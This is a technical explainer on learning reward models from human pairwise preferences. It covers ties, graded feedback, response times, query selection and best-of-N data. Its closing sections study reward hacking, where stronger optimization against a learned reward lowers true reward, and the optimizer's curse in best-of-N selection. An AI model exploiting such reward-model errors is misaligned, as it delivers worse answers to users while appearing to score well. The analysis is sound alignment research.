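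They then ranked answers by the low end of each range, which penalises answers that are good by one standard but bad by the other. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best version of this method. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. However, a wide range doesn't show why the answers varied, since one person answering inconsistently can produce the same pattern as several people who disagree.

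### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that a standard fit gives less weight to people with strong preferences. If the feature differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fit recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over their choices, where p is the probability that they choose the first answer over the second. This weight is close to zero for someone who nearly always has a clear preference.

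Their alternative, the sign estimator, picks the reward function that puts the chosen option first in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the predicted gap. In the example with 55% and 45% of people, it ranks the options A, B, C, because that order matches the majority's choice on every pair. A standard fit puts B above A because it also fits how often each option wins.

Aouad and colleagues prove that the sign estimator recovers the order of average utilities if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. Under that assumption, for each person whose utility for A minus utility for B is above average, another person's is below average by the same amount. If the average difference is zero, the two people's chances of choosing A add up to 1, so the vote splits evenly. Raising the average difference raises everyone's chance of choosing A, so the majority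 always favours the option with the higher average utility.

The assumption fails when 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 5. The average preference is then 0.8 towards B, with the majority 1.8 from it towards A and the minority 4.2 from it towards B. A still gets 51.4% of the votes, so the sign estimator also picks A. On a single pair, both methods follow the majority, and they can differ only when the learner pools many pairs.

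The sign estimator may also need more data than a standard fit. Aouad and colleagues prove that its error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of answers. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times for a standard fit whose model is right.

A test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini predicted how each would choose between answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. With 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator's result differed from the average preference on about 8% of pairs, compared with 12% to 13% for a standard fit. The simulated preferences were not exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry. But the simulated people differed only moderately.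 Any two differed by an average of 10 percentage points in their probability of choosing a given answer, and the test did not include a minority with very strong preferences.

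## Questions and answer formats that help with close pairs

A forced choice between two answers shows the learner only which one an annotator picked. A developer can also ask how much better the winner is, time annotators' decisions, choose the pairs more carefully, or let annotators declare a tie. Some of these changes make a close pair easier to rank, while others mainly show how close it is.

### Letting annotators declare a tie

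In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties by supposing that people cannot perceive very small differences. An annotator perceives the reward gap plus some random noise, and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α. With θ = e^α, this gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(\theta e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})}$$

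If θ is 1, annotators never declare a tie. If θ is 3, they declare a tie half the time when two options are exactly equal.

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from Luce's rule that the odds of A beating B depend only on their weights. It keeps those odds at e^Δ and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A+r_B}}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A+r_B}}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A+r_B}}}$$

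Here, two equal options tie half the time when ν = 1. If a developer drops the ties, the remaining answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly under Davidson's formula, but not under Rao and Kupper's.

Most preference datasets force a choice. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does if people follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick at random whenever they would have declared a tie. A Bradley–Terry fit then estimates the gap as

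$$\hat\Delta=\Delta+\ln\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

The table applies this with θ = 3 and adds the estimate from dropping the ties.

| True gap | Share who declare a tie | Estimate from forced choices | Estimate with ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2% | 4.5 | 6.1 |

Forcing annotators to choose makes preferences look weaker than they are, while dropping ties makes them look stronger. Forced choices shrink small gaps by a quarter and subtract at most ln((1 + θ²)/2θ), or 0.51, from large ones. Both methods still rank the options correctly, but random guesses in forced choices mean the learner needs more answers. At a gap of 0.1, reaching 95% confidence takes about 1,900 forced choices, compared with about 960 answers when annotators can declare a tie.

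That comparison depends on the guesses being random. Someone who would have declared a tie may still have a faint impression of which answer is better and follow it when forced to choose. In that case, the forced choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the learner needs the usual 1,100 answers. The tie option then saves only about one answer in nine, and it becomes a disadvantage if annotators declare ties on more than about 62% of exactly equal pairs.

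People use ties mostly for close pairs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes each. The median tie rate was 21.1% where the margin among decisive votes was 0.1 or less, and it fell as the margin grew. But annotators differ in how readily they declare a tie. In a study of expert judgments of visual quality, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports individual tie rates from 0% to 25.7%. Annotators with higher rates agreed less with the consensus, so they probably declared some ties where others could see a difference. A model with one θ for everyone would fit neither the annotators who declare ties often nor those who rarely do.

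### Training on ties

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability, multiplied by a constant, as that answer's reward, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit these rewards to the comparisons. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how nearly tied pairs affect DPO. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair.

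Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. Chen and colleagues avoided this drop in quality when they labelled the pairs as ties and used the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula. The model also stayed closer to its original version, which makes sense because a tie is evidence that training should leave the relative probabilities of the two answers unchanged. However, these ties came from a metric, and people might have judged different pairs to be tied.

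Liu, Ge and Zhu also had no ties labelled by people. They used two large language models to label ties in HH-RLHF, which marked only 847 and 3,553 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties. In a separate test on the original forced choices, they corrected for the shrinkage during training. With θ = 5, this raised the accuracy of a very small language model from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 54% to 56% of the comparisons that had a winner. The developer has to choose θ, since the dataset doesn't record who would have declared a tie.

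*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes letting labellers stay silent when they cannot tell two answers apart, then modelling the silence as a tie during training. The paper reports that data labelled this way by small AI models produced better-aligned systems than data from large models or human experts who had to pick one answer. It concludes that accounting for the limits of what a labeller can distinguish matters more than using a more capable labeller.

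The method also sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad", which gives the learner some of the information about absolute quality that comparisons lack. The reported gains come from the whole method, including new training objectives, so they don't isolate the effect of letting raters decline to pick a winner.

An annotator who gives no answer may see no difference, or may not understand the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends offering separate "unsure" or "cannot judge" options, with no penalty for using them. It also suggests checking items that get many such answers for ambiguity. Abstentions still do not explain why the people who did choose split evenly. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that, in its model, abstentions identify how often people have no preference either way, and repeated questions to the same annotator identify lasting disagreement.

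### Asking how much better

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose training on graded answers by turning each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better". They assume only that annotators are unbiased, meaning that the average Z for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If that share is 80%, the condition holds when 80% of annotators say "better" and 20% say "worse". It also holds when 60% say "better" and 40% say "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

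If d is the predicted gap and σ is the logistic function, the reward model minimises

$$-Z\ln\sigma(d)-(1-Z)\ln\sigma(-d)$$

This penalty is linear in Z, so all sets of grades that meet the condition lead to the same ideal reward model. With finer grades, training can reach it with less noise. In the example, the "same" option cuts the variance of Z from 0.16 to 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer feedback never increases the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise. They also prove that a lower complexity gives a better guarantee on new data.

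This could greatly reduce the number of answers needed to settle a near-tie. If 52.5% of people prefer A, the condition holds when 95% of annotators say "same", 5% say "better" and nobody says "worse". Fifty-nine such answers have a 95% chance of including at least one "better", which settles the order. But annotators must already know which option most people prefer for nobody to say "worse". If they report only their own reactions, some will say "worse", and the reduction shrinks or disappears even though the condition still holds.

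The experiments simulated the favourable case. Liu, Pan and colleagues took the preference probabilities from a large reward model and generated grades using only the two levels nearest to each probability. They then trained two smaller reward models and tested them on a different benchmark, RewardBench:

| Feedback | Accuracy, Llama-3.2-1B | Accuracy, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
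| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On pairs like those in the training data, even the exact probabilities added only about half a percentage point.

In another test, they kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties raised accuracy on similar data by about one point, while results on RewardBench showed no consistent trend. The predicted probabilities improved much more, with their average penalty against the large reward model's probabilities falling from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Always predicting 50% would give a penalty of 0.69, so the models trained without ties were badly overconfident even though they ordered most pairs correctly. Training on ties alone failed, since a model that gives every answer the same reward fits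 such data perfectly.

The numbers attached to the grades are hard to justify. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. Their experiments used 80%, and the paper's plain-language summary for ICML 2025 gives 60% as an example. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these percentages correspond to reward gaps of 1.1, 1.4 and 0.4. Estimating how many people prefer an answer also differs from reporting how strongly one prefers it. If everyone notices and slightly prefers a corrected spelling, an annotator following the guideline should choose "better", not "slightly better".

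*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns the boundaries between grades from the data instead. It extends the threshold idea behind the Rao–Kupper model to seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and fits the thresholds together with the rewards. That avoids choosing the numbers by hand, but sharing thresholds across annotators still relies on them using the grade labels the same way.

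Some evidence suggests that people's grades carry information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) hid one annotator's judgment on each item in HelpSteer3, a dataset with graded preferences, and tried to predict its direction from the others' grades. The hidden judgment agreed with the others more often when their grades were stronger. The test covered only items where the remaining annotators all favoured the same answer, so it left out the pairs that divided them.

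In another format, people rate both options side by side and then say which they prefer. *SAM Audio* (2025), which describes a system for isolating sounds in recordings, found that adding the preference question improved agreement and widened the difference between the two ratings by about 0.15 points on average. Each item took about two minutes, compared with one minute for a comparison alone. People still rated an output lower when they heard it next to a better one.

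### Timing the answers

People usually take longer to choose between options that they value almost equally. The drift-diffusion model from psychology explains why. As a person gathers evidence, the running total drifts towards the better option at a speed proportional to the reward gap, while noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses when the total reaches one of two boundaries. When the gap is small, the drift is slow, so the total usually takes longer to reach a boundary.

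*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) places the boundaries at ±1/2 and sets the drift equal to the reward gap. The choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the average response time is

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}$$

If we score each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average score is tanh(Δ/2), and dividing it by twice the average decision time gives Δ. This still works when nearly everyone chooses A.

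Using the same measure of information as for choices alone, the model gives:

| Reward gap | Average time, compared with an exact tie | Information from the choice | Information from choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.249 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.105 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 39% | 0.0066 | 0.099 |

Response times therefore add almost nothing to direct votes on a near-tie, but they make clear preferences much easier to measure, which can help with close pairs indirectly. In the earlier example of accuracy and brevity, the learner needed about 3,500 questions about clear pairs to order C and D. With response times, it would need about 2,600.

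Response times can also guard against lopsided noise, in which the worse option wins most of the votes. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, prove that they can reveal a preference without any assumption about the distribution of the noise. Let p be the share of choices that go to A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of choices of A and of B that people have made by time t. A is at least as good as B if

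$$(1-p)\,F_B(t)\;\le\;p\,F_A(t)\qquad\text{for every } t$$

In other words, if we count the quickest answers first, A is never behind.

The proof assumes that people decide faster when they perceive a larger difference at that moment. Let D be the perceived advantage of A. A choice of A by time t means that D is at least some amount d, and a choice of B by time t means that D is at most −d. The condition therefore says that P(D ≥ d) is at least P(D ≤ −d) for every d. The average of D equals

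$$\int_0^\infty \big[P(D\ge d)-P(D\le -d)\big]\,\mathrm{d}d$$

so it cannot be negative. Since the noise averages out to zero, the average of D is the true gap.

In the earlier two-program example, the 40% of annotators who noticed A's advantage perceived a larger difference than the 60% who missed it, so they should answer faster. A therefore leads among the quick answers, although B leads overall. The condition holds for neither program, so the learner cannot infer which is better, but the response times give a reason to doubt the majority's choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that when the noise is symmetric, the condition always identifies the better option if the choices and times are known exactly.

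With symmetric noise, response times can also rank two options that nobody has compared directly. Suppose Z beats both X and Y, but people choose Z over X slowly and Z over Y quickly. Then X is closer to Z in value, and therefore better than Y. For each pair, the time to use is the (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times for choosing Z, where p is Z's share of the votes in that pair. Z's perceived advantage falls below zero with probability 1 − p and, because the noise is symmetric, exceeds twice its true advantage equally often. Those large perceived advantages produce the fastest choices of Z, so this percentile is the response time when the perceived advantage is exactly twice the true one.

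*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combined choices with response times to learn linear reward functions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that this work and related studies needed substantially less data than methods using choices alone. The 2025 paper also extends the approach to more complex reward functions, with a training objective designed so that small errors in the response-time model do not bias the learned reward.

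*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that when people disagree, choices and response times together can recover the average preference from anonymous answers, which choices alone cannot. For example, if 70% prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 5, A narrowly wins the vote even though the average favors B. The drift-diffusion model predicts that the minority will answer more than twice as fast. The proof requires everyone to use the same decision boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious, but caution varies between people and can change over time.

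Raw response times are hard to interpret because people read at different speeds and texts vary in length. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) groups similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest instead of converting times into reward gaps. The reward model then learns to predict larger gaps for the faster comparisons. With simulated response times, this method matched the standard one using 61% to 83% of the data. The language-model experiments used agreement between annotators as the signal of preference strength, so they do not show how well the method works with real response times.

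### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A learner that chooses its own questions might ask about the pairs whose answers it can least predict. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that people may also find those questions hard to answer.

Suppose a robot can ask a person one of two questions. On the first, it thinks the person is equally likely to prefer A by 2 or B by 2. On the second, it thinks the person is equally likely to prefer C by 0.1 or D by 0.1. The robot gives each answer a 50% chance on both questions, so a rule that selects questions with unpredictable answers rates them equally. But the person will choose the option they prefer 88% of the time on the first question and only 52.5% of the time on the second.

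Bıyık and colleagues instead choose questions by information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty it would still have if it knew the person's true reward function. The gain is 0.47 bits for the first question and 0.0018 bits for the second, about 260 times less. In simulations and a user study, the method produced easier questions and learned the reward faster. The method relies on the robot's model of human error, so a robot that underestimates how hard a comparison is will still ask it.

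A learner that chooses which pairs to ask about can also learn things that passively collected pairs may never reveal. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If the pairs come from an unknown source and people never err, a learner can efficiently predict the answers to similar questions, but it may be unable to recover the weights, because many sets of weights can give the same answers on the pairs it sees.

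Even the guarantee for predicting preferences fails when answers are noisy. Ge and colleagues prove this with a case where the learner always sees the same extremely close pair and has to work out which of two almost equally likely answers is more likely. They show that prediction becomes efficient again if the pairs are spread out well enough and the noise satisfies a condition that limits near-ties.

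A learner that can choose any pair can recover the weights efficiently with or without noise. Suppose a person never errs and the learner wants to know how much accuracy is worth one point of brevity. It can ask the person to choose between half a point of accuracy and a full point of brevity, then raise or lower the amount of accuracy depending on the answer. Each question halves the remaining range, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The later questions are near-ties, so with noise they need many repeats. Language-model developers also can't ask for an answer that is exactly half a point more accurate and otherwise unchanged.

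Some evidence still favours asking about close pairs. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained language models over several rounds of annotation and found that labels on pairs with small margins were generally more useful than labels on random or large-margin pairs. A small margin before annotation may only mean that the model hasn't yet learned a difference that people find obvious.

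### Comparing the best of several answers

Developers often create clearer pairs through best-of-N sampling. They generate N answers to a prompt, pick the best, and pair it with either the worst of the rest or a random one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what a reward model learns from such pairs.

They begin with a version in which the rejected answer is a fresh sample from the language model. Let F(y) be the share of the model's answers that are no better than y. Answer y is the best of N only if the other N − 1 answers are no better, so if each individual answer is rare, its chance of being chosen is about N·F(y)^(N−1) times its original probability. A Bradley–Terry fit learns the logarithm of that ratio, and the learned gap between y and a worse answer y′ is approximately

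$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

The learned reward keeps the true order, but its gaps no longer measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. The gap between answers at the 90th and 80th percentiles is 0.12 with N = 2 and 1.8 with N = 16, although people's preferences are the same in both cases. True rewards affect these gaps only through the ranking. The learned gap between two answers grows if the language model starts to produce more answers that fall between them in quality.

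When the rejected answer is drawn from the same N candidates as the chosen one, the better answer in a pair always wins. The Bradley–Terry model then has no finite best fit, as with a person who never errs, but in practice limits on the reward model keep the learned reward gaps finite. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with such limits, as N grows these gaps approach those learned from independently drawn rejected answers.

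Larger gaps leave room for larger errors, but increasing N also lowers connectivity, because more of the comparisons involve the very best answers and few are between middling ones. In simulations, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values once there were 8,192 comparisons, and with 131,072 it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. With real prompts and answers, labelled by a strong reward model, larger N helped when data were scarce and made little difference when they were plentiful. N = 16 with 2,048 comparisons was as accurate as N = 2 with 8,192.

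Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger N when human labels are scarce. But finding the best of N answers in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons, not the log₂N they estimate, which is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 answers to 2,048 prompts would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed at N = 2. A larger N saves human effort only if people can pick the best of a group at a glance, as they sometimes can with images.

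The analysis also assumes that the labeller always finds the best answer. If the rewards of 16 answers are drawn at random from a range of 2, the top two differ by only about 0.12 on average, so labellers would often pick the wrong one. This error matters less than it would in a direct comparison of the two, because the second-best answer is still clearly better than most of the answers it might be paired with.

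Changing which answers the language model produces can widen the gaps that matter most. Pukdee and colleagues found that including more low-scoring answers improved accuracy on a safety dataset, while including more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. They suggest mediocre answers help by falling between harmful and acceptable ones.

### Dropping close pairs or keeping them

Many developers remove close pairs. For Llama 3, Meta collected four grades of preference but trained only on pairs that annotators marked "better" or "significantly better". *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) keeps a pair of answers for safety training only if their safety scores differ by more than a set margin and the preferred answer is safe enough.

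Experiments with DPO support this practice. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) scored four images for each prompt and trained image generators on either the pair with the largest score difference, the pair with the smallest, or all six pairs. Training on the largest differences worked best, training on all six pairs came second, and training on the smallest differences harmed performance.

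However, the widest gap in scores is not always best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) chose answers by how many standard deviations their scores were above or below the average. Pairing an answer two deviations above the average with one two deviations below usually beat pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Pairing one answer two deviations above the average with another one deviation above did poorly, with a length-adjusted win rate of 34.63%. Even the weakest choice of pairs did not make the model worse than it was before training.

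*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) agrees that close pairs can destabilise training with preference objectives, but uses them differently. Its method, MixDPO, moves from easy pairs to harder ones during training. It applies a preference objective to the easy pairs and ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, to the hard ones. On three benchmarks with AI judges, MixDPO consistently beat DPO and several variants. The result shows that the text of close pairs is useful. It is weaker evidence that the comparisons are useful, since a model can benefit from imitating a good answer without learning why someone preferred it to an equally good alternative.

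The effect of dropping answers also depends on how the developer selects them. Removing whole pairs because the two texts are nearly identical doesn't favour either answer, but removing votes because the annotator said "slightly better" keeps only the stronger reactions. Under the threshold model, the remaining votes still favour the preferred text overall, and the learner loses little information about the order of a near-tie. But they exaggerate small gaps, by 50% in the earlier example with θ = 3 and by up to 100% with a higher threshold. This distortion is acceptable if the developer needs only the order, but a developer who wants the size of the preference should keep the weak answers and use a model that allows for them.

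## When confusing near-equal options does harm

A system that picks the worse of two options loses only the difference in reward between them. If someone values one restaurant at 0.01 more than another, sending them to the wrong one loses 0.01, which is too little to justify collecting 110,000 answers. The preferences that are hardest to learn therefore do the least harm when the system gets them wrong, at least when it decides once, between the same two options that people compared.

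### What a single decision can lose

Suppose a learner collects n answers about A and B and picks the option with more votes. For a small gap Δ, the majority is wrong with probability at most about e^(−nΔ²/8), and a wrong choice costs Δ, so

$$\text{expected loss}\;\le\;\Delta\,e^{-n\Delta^2/8}$$

The derivative of the right-hand side is (1 − nΔ²/4)e^(−nΔ²/8), which is zero at Δ = 2/√n. The bound therefore peaks at

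$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\,e^{-1/2}\;\approx\;\frac{1.2}{\sqrt n}$$

A mistake does less harm when the gap is smaller than that, and mistakes quickly become rare when it is larger. The table shows both effects for 100 answers, with the middle columns calculated using the normal approximation.

| Reward gap Δ | Chance of picking the worse option | Expected loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 0.005 | 0.01 |
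| 0.1 | 31% | 0.031 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.032 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 1 | Almost none | Almost none | 0.000004 |

The normal approximation gives a peak of 0.34/√n, so 100 answers keep the expected loss below about 0.035 whatever the gap is.

In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) call this loss the simple regret. They study a learner that tries one of K options at a time and sees a payoff between 0 and 1. After n trials, no method can guarantee an expected loss below √(K/n)/20 for every set of payoffs, so the 1/√n rate is close to the best possible. They also point out that checking only whether a learner found the best option ignores how close its choice came.

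*Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice* (Manski and Tetenov, 2016) makes a similar case about medicine. Researchers usually choose a trial's size to reach a certain statistical power, which Manski and Tetenov consider at most loosely connected to choosing treatments well. They propose choosing a size that allows near-optimal decisions. With majority votes, about 50 answers keep the expected loss below 0.05 whatever the gap between the two options, but identifying the better option with 95% confidence when the gap is 0.05 takes about 4,300.

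Near-ties therefore don't prevent good individual decisions, as long as the preference gap in people's answers equals what they lose when the system chooses the wrong option.

### When people judge an important matter badly

The reward gap Δ is the difference in reward divided by the noise scale s, so the true loss from choosing the worse option is sΔ. Suppose one treatment gives patients one more year of healthy life than another, but people judge them with a noise scale of ten years. The gap is then 0.1, and people choose the better treatment 52.5% of the time. They might choose the better of two almost equally funny jokes just as often. After 100 answers, the learner still picks the worse treatment 31% of the time, and each patient who receives it loses a year of healthy life.

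In the original units, the largest expected loss is about 0.34s/√n, or a third of a year per patient in this example. Halving the noise scale, perhaps by asking specialists or giving people better information, reduces that loss as much as collecting four times as many answers. But choices alone don't reveal the noise scale, so a developer needs other evidence, such as how patients fared, to know whether the difference between options in a close vote is trivial.

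When people disagree, a vote can also be close even though one option is much worse on average. In the earlier example where 70% prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 5, the fitted gap is only 0.055, yet choosing A leaves people 0.8 worse off on average than choosing B. If errors favour the worse option by more than the gap, the bound above fails because collecting more answers makes the wrong choice more likely.

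### When later options differ more than the training pairs

Suppose a scheduling assistant learns from comparisons between daily plans. Its user values each hour of free time at 2, in units of the noise scale. The plans in each training pair differ by only 0.05 hours (three minutes) of free time, so the gap in value is 0.1. Later, the assistant chooses between plans that differ by five hours, and the gap is 10.

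With a hundred answers about the training pairs, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.2. Dividing by 0.05 gives a standard error of 4 for the value of an hour, twice the true value. The assistant therefore has a 31% chance of concluding that its user dislikes free time. That mistake causes a loss of 0.1 on a training pair but 10 on the later choice, so the expected loss rises from 0.031 to 3.1.

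In general, if later differences are k times as large as those in training, the same answers can lead to k times the loss, and bringing the loss back down takes k² times as many answers. Here k is 100, so the developer would need 10,000 times as many. The developer would need far fewer answers by asking about plans that differ by an hour, where three votes give the right order 96% of the time, but would have to know that free time matters and be able to write such plans.

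The example also assumes that every hour is worth the same. If the fifth free hour is worth less than the first, the later gap will be below 10. Other quantities have effects that grow faster than the amount, as when a slightly larger dose of a drug is harmless and a much larger one is fatal.

### When training magnifies an error

The ideal RLHF solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales, so the odds between two answers are

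$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)}\;e^{\beta(r_A-r_B)}$$

The penalty for drifting from the original model has a weight of 1/β, though many papers write β for this weight. With a weight of 0.02, an error of 0.1 in the learned gap multiplies the odds by e^(0.1/0.02) = e⁵, or about 148. Two equally good answers that began at 50% each would end at 99.3% and 0.7%.

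Confusing near-equal options makes the model less varied, but it doesn't by itself lose much reward. If every learned reward is within 0.1 of the true one, the learned rewards can overestimate the trained model by at most 0.1 and underestimate the best possible model by at most 0.1. The trained model therefore scores at most 0.2 below the best possible one on the RLHF objective with the true reward. The danger comes from an answer whose learned reward is badly wrong, especially one so rare before training that the error had little effect.

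*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. The original model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the learned reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious score. If the spurious score is 0 for the first two answers and 1 for the third, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The third answer then scores 0.1 higher than the first, although its true acceptability is 0.5 lower.

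| β | Share of the third answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.47 |

Moderate training helps because the learned reward correctly ranks the two common answers. Stronger training mostly produces the rare answer that the reward model overrates.

### When a system picks the highest of many estimates

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value tends to select one the system has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen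 option's error averages zero or more.

The effect is strongest when the options are tied. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the winner's value is 0.56σ too high on average with two tied options, 0.85σ with three and 1.54σ with ten. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced values. The average overestimate falls to 0.54σ when neighbouring options are σ apart and to 0.07σ when they are 3σ apart. (The original paper had put the first of these at 0.22σ.)

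Overestimating one of several tied options does no harm if the system has to pick one of them anyway. But suppose it can also keep an existing arrangement whose value it knows to be 0. If it considers one new plan worth −1, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 1, it wrongly switches 16% of the time. If it considers ten such plans and compares the one with the highest estimate to the existing arrangement, it wrongly switches 82% of the time.

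This problem arises with language models in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that the gap between learned and true reward grows as optimisation gets stronger. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

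Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between annotators. A separate reward model supplied the "true" reward. In some runs, as the number of answers to choose from (N) grew, the true reward rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. Choosing randomly among the N answers, with higher-scoring ones more likely, avoided the fall once the researchers had tuned how strongly to favour high scores, which requires a sample of answers whose true reward is known.

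Noise doesn't always have this effect. *Whether or Where* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that true rewards have an upper limit and that errors are independent of them. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true reward of the best-of-N pick never falls as N grows. If very large errors are more common, as in a Student-t distribution, the highest scores eventually carry almost no information about true reward, and best-of-N does no better than a random pick. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so errors there matter far more than average accuracy.

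Best-of-N can do worse than picking at random if the reward model's scores are noisier for bad answers than for good ones. Suppose 90% of answers are worth 1 and get scores with a standard deviation of 1, while 10% are worth 0 and get scores with a standard deviation of 3. Over 99% of scores above 5 then belong to the bad answers, because their scores vary more. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, best-of-N failed in this way even though the reward model ordered about 83% of pairs correctly.

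Such failures were rare in tests of real reward models. One test covered 13 models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. For these six, limiting the number of answers raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with always using 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as the new measure did. A separate test of four reward models used up to 256 answers to each maths problem. None showed a clear fall in correctness as the number of answers grew when they scored each answer together with its question, but one did when it scored the answers alone. Neither test covers questions of taste and values that have no checkable answer.

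### When small losses add up

If a system chooses the worse of two options that differ in value by 0.1, and makes that choice for a million people, the total loss is 100,000. After 100 answers, the system has a 31% chance of making this mistake, so the expected total loss is 31,000.

A system can do much better if it sees how its choices turn out and keeps learning. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, considers one that knows the size of the gap but not which option is better. It tries both for a while and then commits to the one that did better. With a well-chosen trial period, its expected total loss over T decisions is below

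$$\Delta+2.5\sqrt{T}$$

For a million decisions, that is about 2,500, or 0.0025 per decision.

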